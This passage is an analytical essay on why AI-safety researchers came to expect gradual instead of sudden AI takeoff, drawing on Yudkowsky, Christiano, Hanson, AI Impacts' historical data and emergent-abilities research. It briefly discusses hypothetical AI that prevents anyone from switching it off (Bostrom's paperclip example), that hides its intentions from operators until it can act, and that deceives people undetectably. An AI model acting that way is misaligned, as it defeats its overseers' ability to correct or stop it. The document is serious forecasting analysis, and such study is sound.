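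Another reply is that humans did not suddenly become cleverer. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who took part in the 2021 discussions, summarised the gradualists as believing that human brains merely passed the point at which culture could accumulate, and that accumulated culture made spaceships possible. Pope builds on a similar point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, whose title refers to a sudden leap in an AI's general abilities. Animals lose most of what they learn when they die, but humans found a way to pass more of it on. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove, because what a system learns stays in its parameters, which developers can copy. Cultural accumulation seems to explain much of humanity's rapid progress without a hidden core of intelligence, though it does not show that no such core exists.

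### A missing insight

The day after *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky posted *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which defines an insight as knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. The main example is Newton's calculus. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually the special cases cover almost everything they meet, and general addition no longer offers them any advantage. These creatures would have shown steady progress on a benchmark of sums without coming closer to understanding addition.

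Suppose a field has 1,000 problems and each takes a month to solve. After five years, a worker has solved 60. If someone then finds a method that solves any of them in an hour, the remaining 940 take less than six months of ordinary working days. Nothing in the first five years of results would have suggested this. If general intelligence depends on an insight of this kind, AI could improve slowly at separate tasks for decades and then improve at most of them at once, and the first group to have the insight would be far ahead. Bostrom similarly argues in *Superintelligence* that if programmers lack one key idea for a long time, AI might pass from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. Ngo adds that a delay could make the jump larger, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

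A mathematical proof with one essential step missing proves nothing, even if the other nineteen steps are correct. Yudkowsky argues similarly in the 2021 commentary that an AI system built on 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability of one built on all 20. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explicitly compares AI to mathematics in the follow-up discussion that Yudkowsky and Christiano published. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for seven years. Bensinger argues that if physics had allowed somebody to build a nuclear weapon in that way, then somebody could have done so, however strange it would have seemed to people who studied the history of earlier inventions. He used the example to clarify the principle and did not expect AI to be that extreme.

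Mathematics is less all-or-nothing in practice than this suggests. Before Wiles, others had verified Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to four million and had connected it to a broader conjecture, which gave Wiles a way to approach the proof. Whether AI is similar depends on whether a nearly complete system would have some value, as these partial results did, or very little.

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano asked believers in a fast takeoff for their best historical examples. Besides humans, Yudkowsky's answers included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and three cases from AI: AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players; AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes; and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Christiano replied that few people had worked on aeroplanes because the first ones were worth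 so little. He argued that a small idea with a huge effect should be rare in a large industry, where many people are already looking for improvements, and that AI was becoming a large industry.

A commenter on the essay suggested looking at algorithms, where a better idea can change how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Sorting n items by comparing every pair takes about n² steps, while a good method takes about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. Christiano asked for a case where a sudden gain like this had a significant economic effect. Even one would have made him more sympathetic, and many would have changed his view substantially. The commenter could offer only some unpublished work of little commercial interest, and thought that problems many people care about go through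 such a jump at most once or twice. Christiano's request was reasonable but hard to meet, since even a brilliant algorithm usually takes years to spread through the economy.

The debate over whether AI advances through a few big ideas or many small ones predates deep learning. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 mailing-list exchange, discusses Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO could revise its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded that the field had already made most of its big wins, and had turned to collecting common-sense facts by hand in a project called Cyc. One correspondent cites this conclusion as the lesson of EURISKO. The other answers that Lenat succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones. Ten years later, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* again argued for small ideas, writing that some systems are just a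 mass of details that have to be mastered one by one.

Even if a great insight exists, its discoverer might not keep the advantage. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees could not copy a useful human gene, whereas people copy one another's inventions all the time. An insight that spread within months would advance the whole field and leave no single winner. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would be improving its own mind, and that humans could not install a better brain algorithm in themselves. His reply explains why people would fall behind the AI, but not why competing AI projects would.

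Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, thought the word "discontinuity" misrepresented his view. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he says the main question is whether early progress in general AI will come from existing systems improving along their current curves or from new systems that start on much steeper ones. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned without any leap during training, but DeepMind had rebuilt the earlier design. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she had always used "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between one system and its predecessor, so the two sides were closer on the definition than Soares had thought. New systems of the kind Soares described are also one way Google DeepMind's continuity assumption could fail.

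Shah pressed Bensinger on whether AI contains anything comparable to the new physics of the atomic bomb. Shah would put the chance of an abrupt jump in a technology he knew little about at about 5 per cent, and would raise it if the details gave him a reason to, such as entirely new physics. He saw nothing like that in AI. Bensinger thought the existence of humans was reason enough to raise the estimate, and said that someone already in a bookshop should not worry that most shops sell no books.

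The central disagreement is whether today's systems are early versions of general intelligence or something different in kind. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, describes Yudkowsky as seeing GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo replies that memorising enough patterns requires some understanding of them, so the difference is one of degree. Yudkowsky also says that he would be "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the decisive leap. The missing-insight view is therefore compatible with impressive AI before the leap, which makes it hard to refute by pointing to such AI. Steven Byrnes still held a version of this view in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expected a change of method much larger than the arrival of the transformer, based on algorithmic tricks in the human brain that AI does not yet use.

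### Reasoning from the limit

It is often easier to predict where a process ends up than how it gets there. Nobody can predict how many heads ten coin tosses will give, but over a very large number of tosses the share will settle near one half. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about AI. In the 2021 conversation, he says his more confident claims concern what happens after AI has risen out of a metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence has subsided. Elsewhere he says this height should not be far above human level and may be below it. He suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann could probably have reached it if he had been able to think much faster, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself.

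Bostrom reached conclusions about very capable AI by taking a simple case to its extreme, a familiar method in philosophy. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would, if it were powerful enough, gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, because both would help it make paperclips. The same holds for almost any other goal. One can make this argument without knowing how the AI was built.

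This generality is useful for thinking about danger, but it means the argument cannot establish a sudden takeoff. An AI would reach superintelligence whether it closed one per cent of the gap every year or the whole gap in a week. Predicting a jump requires a further claim about the path, and Yudkowsky's is that smooth growth in an ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its intentions from its operators has good reason to wait, but a gain of five percentage points would let it hide all of them and act. When Christiano described years of increasingly useful AI before that point, Yudkowsky replied several times that such a period might well occur and that everyone would still die at the end of it.

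In 2018 Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to an outlook he considered common among rationalists. A realist about rationality expects to find a simple, powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal way to make decisions. On this view, intelligence is more like momentum, for which physicists can write exact equations. Ngo thinks it is more like evolutionary fitness, which biologists cannot describe so exactly because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings.

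A conversation about morality prompted the essay. Ngo was willing to accept some contradictions among moral intuitions, and a friend answered that one might as well accept an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). The friend added that if Ngo became far more intelligent, such contradictions would break Ngo's thinking. Ngo replied that there may be no single correct way to scale a person up. By 2020, Ngo had come to think that the real disagreement was over how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence reveals about the systems people will build.

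The outlook fits well with sudden jumps, since somebody can discover a short theory all at once, while a mass of details takes time to work out. But Ngo offered it mainly to explain his doubts about MIRI's theoretical research, and its link to takeoff speeds is an inference. One critic replied that giving up the outlook entirely would hardly change the case for that research.

### Links between training and view

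Ngo came closer to a claim about training when he later compared machine-learning concepts with those of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Before language models, machine-learning researchers specified a goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. The idea of simply telling an AI what to do in English made little sense to many of them. "Situational awareness", a system's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it, seemed equally strange. Ngo thinks language models have vindicated the alignment researchers on both ideas, and he regrets the effort he and others put into translating these ideas into machine-learning terms.

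Ngo links people's field to what they find easy to think about. He does not say that machine-learning concepts led anyone to expect smooth progress, though someone who thinks in terms of rewards and scores might naturally expect progress to follow a smooth curve. He is also trying to develop new concepts of his own, and criticises much of the present alignment community for clinging to vague ones.

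Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes the most direct connection in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). He guesses that people's intuitions about continuity depend more on how they do mathematics than on specific observations, and that a lifetime of technical reasoning makes these intuitions hard to change. His only evidence is the long, inconclusive argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. He also doesn't say which kind of mathematics leads to which view. Mathematics students learn both logic, in which statements are either true or false, and calculus, which is largely about continuous change.

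Yudkowsky attributes his distrust of plausible-sounding gradualist arguments partly to experiences outside both fields. In the 2021 follow-up, he says he spent years writing essays in the belief that, if the world had produced one person like him, it must contain many others who could become similar if given a much larger dose of concentrated hints than he had received. Few appeared. He had also heard that Steve Jobs could not find a successor at Apple who was 90 per cent as good. When Ngo asked for a source, it turned out to be a friend's remark in conversation. Christiano did not see what individual people's abilities had to do with technological progress.

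### Curves chosen afterwards

The earlier entrants' main criticism of people who trust trends is that almost any development looks smooth to someone who can choose the measure afterwards. Yudkowsky points out that an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, there was an almost self-sustaining one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but these did not fly 80 per cent slower. One reader of the debate made the same complaint about Go. A graph of playing strength inside DeepMind between 2014 and 2018 might well have been continuous, but the field had existed for half a century, and nobody outside the company could see the graph.

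The reactor shows why the choice of measure matters. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. This raised k, the average number of new fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. If a steady source adds 100 neutrons in each generation, and each generation produces k times its own number, the total settles at 100/(1 − k). The total is 1,000 when k is 0.9, 10,000 when k is 0.99 and 100,000 when k is 0.999. At k = 1 it never settles. Each time the team pulled the rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, so anyone extrapolating from earlier pulls would have expected it to level off again. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

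Fermi understood neutrons well enough to announce beforehand that this time the count would not level off. He could have plotted the reciprocal of the settled count, (1 − k)/100, which falls in a straight line to zero as k approaches one. That smooth line would have predicted the jump, but drawing it required knowing what to plot. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky draws the lesson that people should look for the causes of growth in intelligence and rely less on comparisons with past events.

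Yudkowsky admits in the same report that no one has a theory of intelligence as good as Fermi's theory of neutrons. A commenter on the 2008 post had already noticed that the example could count against him. Fermi had a precise model and made a precise prediction, while Yudkowsky was mostly warning that other people's models might fail.

Christiano responded in 2021 by proposing measures in advance, such as how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how the quality of the results changes when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. A comment on *Continuity Assumptions* attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky the similar view that some curves will look continuous in hindsight, but that these will not be the ones with the most practical impact and that nobody could identify them in 2022.

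This criticism of machine-learning intuition is partly right. Researchers chose loss before they extrapolated it, not afterwards, and the scaling laws then held for larger models. But they had no formula for turning a given loss into the abilities that matter in a takeoff, such as running a company or deceiving an operator. Someone who has watched hundreds of smooth loss curves may trust forecasts of those abilities more than the success of loss forecasts justifies.

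The criticism applies to jumps as well. In reply to the comment, Kulveit said he would expect some curves to show sudden leaps, mostly in quantities that nobody cares about, and a person who searches the past for leaps will find them just as easily. Yudkowsky chose his examples after the event too. Christiano also asked how someone who distrusts trends accounts for all the years in which batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve by about the usual amount. He argued that Yudkowsky must expect most years to be boring too, or he would be constantly surprised, and that Yudkowsky must have some special reason to make an exception for general intelligence.

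## The case that the expectation came from economics, history or mathematical temperament

In 1998, when hardly anyone worked on AI risk, Robin Hanson was using economic history to forecast a new era of growth. Several later arguments for gradual progress also came from people trained in fields other than machine learning. The newcomers' education may therefore have had little to do with the change of view. The reasons could have come from economics and the history of technology, or some people may find jumps harder to believe in than others.

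### Growth modes and toolboxes

Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, told a mailing list that the history of the world economy looks like a series of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time (*Long-Run Growth Trends*, 1998). He put the current doubling time at 15 years. If history was a guide, the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years and then double in anywhere from one month to four years. A longer paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), describes three modes over the past two million years: hunting, farming and industry. Its main assumption, in a passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, is that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones in relative terms.

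In Hanson's range, output would grow each year by between 19 per cent and about 4,000-fold. He expects fast change, but counts as a gradualist because he expects no single winner. In the earlier transitions, he argues, large parts of the existing world sped up together, and no small part suddenly wiped out the rest. But three growth modes give only two transitions to learn from, which is not much better than Yudkowsky's single case of human evolution.

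The same history also supports a smoother forecast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a LessWrong post, notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. A simple hyperbola is A/(T − t), where A sets the scale, t is the date, and T is the future date at which the curve reaches infinity. Output doubles each time T − t, the time remaining, halves. With 16 years left, the next doubling takes eight years, and the ones after it take four, two and one. A four-year doubling therefore ends before the first one-year doubling begins, which meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. An abrupt switch to Hanson's monthly doubling could fail that test.

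Both forecasts depend on weak data. Katja Grace of AI Impacts mentions in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, an interview by Daniel Filan, that growth stopped accelerating around the 1950s. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had written a heavily mathematical paper on the subject said the data were so bad that the mathematics might add little to an informal debate.

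Hanson's other argument, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general, and that the more specific ones provide most of the value. If an AI needed 1,000 tools of equal value, a laboratory that invented ten of them before anyone else would be ahead by 1 per cent, and it would have to invent hundreds in secret to dominate. If one tool provided half the value, a single discovery might be enough to dominate.

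Language models have made this argument harder to defend. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's expectation of specialised AI, because one system could now do a wide range of tasks. Hanson could answer that a general method may still have to learn a vast number of specific things. But if one method can learn them all, a laboratory with a much better method could pull ahead on most of them at once.

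Hanson (2023) also argues, in *What are reasonable AI fears*, that the feared takeoff requires three rare things together: a very lumpy advance, a broad improvement in abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a 5 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in 8,000. They are probably not independent, however, because a project that made a large and broadly useful advance would have unusually good reasons to keep it secret, and perhaps unusually good means of doing so.

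### A slightly worse AI

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argues from two premises. The first is that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI will already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one would. He concludes that annual growth should pass 30 per cent on its way from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent, and that the most powerful AI will arrive in a world already transformed by weaker AI.

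Christiano supports this with an argument about investors, which he and Yudkowsky reproduce. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would have paid for an AI that could merely transform it, and the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Somebody would almost certainly have taken that opportunity. The same reasoning applies to other bottlenecks. For example, AI that takes a moderate time to put to work will come before AI that people can put to work almost instantly.

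Yudkowsky mostly disputed the second premise. He asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10 per cent as much as Amazon, or the cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples show that a small difference can decide who wins a market, but they are less useful for judging how much the world changes, because customers might have been almost as well off with the runner-up.

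He also doubted that useful AI would show up in world output. An AI might be able to build houses, but in many places the law already stops people from building them. Output could stay close to its usual trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano's economic test could therefore fail even if AI improved smoothly. In the conversation that followed, Christiano accepted a related exception. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing, he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely.

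### Counting jumps in the history of technology

Whether a slightly worse version usually comes first is partly a historical question, and AI Impacts tried to answer it by counting past jumps in progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for instance, made a little over five years' worth of progress in one step in 2007. AI Impacts considered jumps of more than ten years rare, although it had verified only about five of them and had not finished looking. It then examined eleven arguments for treating AI as an exception and found none convincing.

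One of the eleven is that steady technical progress could cross a threshold where its value suddenly rises. AI Impacts replied with an imaginary gun that becomes 100 times as useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres per second. If existing guns fire at only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly 100 times as much to reach the threshold. Bullet speed may then jump, but the new gun costs so much more that buyers get little more for their money. This argument implies that the measures people care about most should change more smoothly than technical ones. The argument is economic theory, and AI Impacts said it did not know how well the evidence supported it.

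*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported a much larger search. AI Impacts (2020) lists Grace, Richard Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as its main authors. They examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first large Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb. Another five brought between ten and 100 years. Dozens more departed from trends that were too noisy or short for this to be remarkable.

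The rate is called low because each trend had, on average, one of the large jumps per thousand years, or a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year. Even that is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts had asked people to suggest cases that looked like jumps.

But the large jumps also accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend, and this figure may be more relevant to AI. Suppose a technology climbs 86 metres at a steady rate over 1,000 years and another 14 metres in a single step. A randomly chosen year has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing the step, but a randomly chosen height has a 14 per cent chance of falling within it. The first figure is relevant to whether AI will jump next year, and the second to whether it will jump past human level, whenever it gets there. Selecting jumpy trends inflates the second figure too, so 14 per cent is better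 read as a rough upper limit, though that is far from negligible.

Grace, the search's lead author, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This moved her slightly away from the position AI Impacts had taken in 2018.

Some of the details favour Christiano. Measures of a product's individual features, such as the size of a ship, had several times as many jumps as other measures. A jump in size did not necessarily make a ship profitable. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no large jumps, although Grace cautioned that this was a small sample.

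In 15 of the 38 trends, however, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be the start of a faster trend. Steady progress in one quantity can also cause a jump in another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later, but it could not fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster as their range increased, and the one that first crossed without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Someone could have predicted this jump in crossing speed from the progress of aeroplanes, but not from the record of crossings by ship.

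### The atomic bomb measured in two ways

The atomic bomb is the clearest jump in the study, and its size depends heavily on the measure. Grace (2015) used the power of an explosive relative to the same weight of TNT. That figure had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, or at most once every 550 years. The Nagasaki bomb raised it from about 2 to about 4,500, which is just over 11 doublings. At 550 years each, 11 doublings equal 6,050 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later raised the estimate to about 7,000 years.

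The number of years of progress a bomb represents also depends on the method of extrapolation. If explosives had gained relative power linearly, at 1.5 points every thousand years, the same bomb would represent about three million years of progress. AI Impacts used the doubling time because it judged the trend to be exponential.

Cost gives a very different result. The estimates below are in approximate 2014 dollars.

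| Explosive | Cost of the energy in one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early atomic bomb, once the factories existed | $16,800 |
| The first nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| US nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

By this measure, the first atomic bombs were no improvement, and a large improvement came only later. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. Still, this pattern is what the argument about the expensive gun predicts, because the United States had spent about $20 billion to get past the threshold.

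A reader responding to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thought this missed the point. The reader argued that people had searched for a measure that made the jump disappear, when what mattered was that physics allowed such a bomb at all. The objection is strong for anyone worried about a single group gaining power, because one aeroplane could not have carried enough TNT to destroy a city. Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. If very capable AI were similar, its high cost would do little to reassure people who did not have it.

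### Kulveit's mathematical temperament

Evidence of this kind will change few minds if Jan Kulveit is right. He argues in *Continuity Assumptions* that intuitions about continuity come from a lifetime of technical reasoning. He compares them to a trained neural network, which one more observation hardly changes, and adds that a clever researcher can often reinterpret the observation to fit their intuitions.

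Kulveit argues that these intuitions affect much more than takeoff. Some people see sharp categories, such as AI that cannot reason generally and AI that can, or AI that is bad at deception and AI whose deception people cannot detect. Others assume there will be systems in between that researchers can learn from. In his experience, people who expect a jump in one of these respects usually expect jumps in the others. A shared habit of thought would explain that, but so would a single argument, because anyone who thinks general reasoning will arrive suddenly has good reason to expect skilful deception to arrive with it.

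In Kulveit's account, the education that matters comes earlier than machine-learning training and is much broader, so a few years of watching loss curves would add little to a lifetime of mathematics. The account therefore competes with the machine-learning hypothesis. It also competes with the idea that people drew the most reasonable conclusion from the historical record, because that idea implies that people who see the same evidence should gradually come to agree.

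A strong prior alone does not prevent agreement, though. Suppose a sceptic gives continuity a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and then sees a series of independent observations, each twice as likely if progress is continuous. Each observation doubles the odds, so after five the sceptic thinks continuity more likely than not. If the sceptic reinterprets every observation so that it seems only 1.1 times as likely if progress is continuous, reaching that point takes 31 observations. Kulveit's account therefore depends mainly on the claim about reinterpretation.

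Kulveit's one example, the long argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, only weakly supports that claim. A commenter doubted that the two had discussed takeoff at all between 2018 and 2021. Kulveit replied that most of their disagreements probably had something to do with continuity, but this assumes part of what he was trying to show.

Temperament can explain why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree, but if people's intuitions hardly change, it cannot explain why the community's average view shifted unless different people joined. Machine learning might have attracted people who already thought in terms of smooth curves, since training a neural network means following a slope downhill in small steps.

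### Who made the arguments, and who accepted them

The backgrounds of the people who made the main arguments fit the rival explanation fairly well. Hanson is an economist. Grace told Filan that her background was in human ecology and philosophy, and that this was one reason AI Impacts tended to do historical projects. She had also been a junior employee at MIRI, where she helped edit Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and she saw some of AI Impacts' research as a response to that paper's call for a new field of study. AI Impacts, an important source of evidence for the gradual view, therefore came partly out of MIRI, the organisation best known for opposing that view.

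Christiano is a less certain case. Wiblin and Harris (2019) introduced him to podcast listeners as a "machine learning researcher and polymath", although his doctoral work was theoretical. His essay answers nine arguments for a fast takeoff. About three of his answers draw on knowledge of AI systems, including one that past AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights. Most of the other answers are about investment, deployment and evolution. This agrees with Bergal's observation that many optimists' reasons did not require technical knowledge.

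Even the argument about investors depends on the assumption that half the money buys most of the ability, which somebody who trains models might find especially natural. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, halving the computing power raises the reducible loss by only about 3.5 per cent. A mathematician who thinks of AI as a proof with a missing step would have no reason to expect anything similar. Christiano wrote the essay before the language-model scaling laws appeared, but he had trained neural networks the year before. Newcomers' training might have made them readier to accept the argument, even if they did not invent it.

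In the comments on Christiano's essay, some readers said what had persuaded them. One moved toward continuous takeoff mainly because of Christiano's reply to the comparison with chimpanzees, and partly because of the idea that a slow takeoff means more change sooner. Another moved strongly in the same direction "from a position of ignorance". A third credited the essay but thought another commenter's graph best explained the change. None of them mentioned benchmarks or training runs.

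One reader who already knew Christiano's position found the essay less convincing than expected and became less confident in continuity. Christiano answered that people who knew his views should react this way about half the time. These are only a few comments, from people who chose to write on LessWrong and mostly did not say what they had studied. Still, Kulveit's account does not easily explain why some readers changed their minds after one essay, and the reasons they gave fit poorly with the machine-learning hypothesis.

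AI Impacts' historical work seems to have persuaded fewer people. Grace thought some readers had changed their minds somewhat, but doubted that opinions had moved much overall. She did not know of any written response to the list of arguments about jumps.

The shift may also have been smaller than people remember. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues that the community became less confident in a discontinuity without abandoning its basic assumptions. A smaller shift would take less to explain, and a well-argued essay might have been enough for many people.

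Neither economics nor machine-learning training explains the timing on its own. Hanson had argued publicly for gradual progress by 2008, and machine-learning researchers had been joining the community for more than two years when Christiano wrote in February 2018 that many people in AI safety still strongly disagreed with him. Christiano's essay combined Hanson's conclusion with a better answer about chimpanzees, and the earlier entrants already knew him well. He rejected many of Hanson's more detailed claims about the messiness of intelligence, telling one reader that they distracted from the strongest part of the case.

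## The case that machine learning teaches researchers to expect surprises

Jacob Steinhardt entered machine learning in 2011 and came to expect more surprises from AI than most of his colleagues did. He explained why in a 2022 series of posts called "More Is Different for AI". His view poses a problem for the machine-learning hypothesis because he drew his evidence for surprises from machine learning itself.

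### Engineering and Philosophy

Steinhardt describes two ways of thinking about the risks of future AI. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems. They look for problems that are already serious or likely to become so, and forecast by extending measured trends. People who take the Philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and reason about them through thought experiments, such as Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. Steinhardt thinks the typical machine-learning researcher has almost no sympathy for Philosophy. He began mostly on the Engineering side himself, though with somewhat more sympathy for Philosophy than is typical.

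This is one insider's impression, though he is well placed to judge. If he is right about his colleagues, machine-learning researchers tend to extrapolate trends, as the hypothesis requires.

The series takes its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed tightly together. Ten thousand cars might travel along a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 might take over an hour. Steinhardt calls such changes emergence and reserves "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Emergence can also be gradual, as when a growing population lets more people specialise in a trade.

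He gives four main examples from AI. Cheap storage made learning from data practical. The idea of statistical translation dates from 1949, but IBM published its first such model in 1988, after storage prices had fallen steeply. Faster hardware later let large neural networks overtake simpler methods that had worked better with few resources. GPT-3 could then pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, an ability called few-shot learning, although nobody had trained it to do so. Its translation score rose from 5 to 25 between versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters. The most recent example was grokking, in which a network starts to solve new problems long after it has memorised the ones it trained on.

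Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He argues that anyone who extrapolates trends should also expect trends to keep breaking more and more often. This makes pure extrapolation self-defeating and gives an Engineer reason to take thought experiments seriously. He also concludes that some failures of future systems will not show up in any present system, and may arrive too quickly for researchers to wait and see. Rohin Shah's optimism, by contrast, depended on small failures coming first.

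The dates are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent. Steinhardt admits that he probably chose the examples selectively and remembered recent ones better. The early changes were also slow. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, a fall of roughly 24 per cent a year. Anyone watching the price could have seen the change coming, but they could not have predicted from it how well statistical methods would work.

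Steinhardt thinks experiments are still useful despite emergence. His biggest disagreement with Philosophy is that he expects findings about present systems to generalise surprisingly far. He cites adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a network give wrong answers, which researchers discovered in 2013. The problem has persisted through at least two qualitative changes in how networks work, and the main partial remedy is still the same. He also cites biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and whose discoveries also held for humans. One reader replied that those biologists already knew a good deal about humans, and that aliens who had seen only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

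Another reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for phase transitions came from Engineering, and that he had shown no case of Philosophy predicting one better. Steinhardt answered that he was not claiming Philosophy was superior. He thought the field's default was about 95 per cent empirical evidence and 5 per cent philosophy, and he recommended something closer to an even split, with 70 to 30 also reasonable. The reader has a point about the track record, because an Engineer can learn from past phase transitions, without thought experiments, that more are likely. Thought experiments might suggest what the next one will be, but Steinhardt's examples do not show that they have done so.

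The objection also makes Steinhardt a better counterexample to the machine-learning hypothesis. If his evidence all came from Engineering, experience in machine learning can teach people to expect breaks from smooth progress. But he had also taught at a rationalist programme, and contact with that community may have made him more receptive to the idea.

### Abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack

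Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected published results for several families of language models and plotted each model's score against the computing power used to train it.

Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction. The score jumped at 13 billion parameters, in a model trained with about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA models needed four or five times as much computation before they improved. Models trained with around 10^22 operations did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did substantially better.

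In one case, the effect of scaling surprised experienced researchers. GPT-3 could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design. The version that succeeded had 540 billion parameters and used about ten times as much training computation as the 62-billion-parameter version.

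These results are weaker evidence of sudden progress over time than they appear to be on the charts. When two neighbouring models differ tenfold in computing power, nobody can tell whether the ability appeared all at once or grew steadily between them. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, a tenfold gap would represent about 20 months. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models, and may depend on how they were trained. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size had not, possibly because of better data.

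### The choice of metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, errors are independent, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are correct. Its accuracy is then p^L. As models grow, p can rise smoothly while p^L stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

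The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. The table shows a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

A researcher who counts correct steps sees a modest improvement, from 16 to almost 20, while one who counts completed tasks sees a nearly useless system become fairly reliable. A small test can exaggerate the change further. At 70 per cent accuracy per step, the system completes about one task in 1,250, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 tasks.

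Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each of the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

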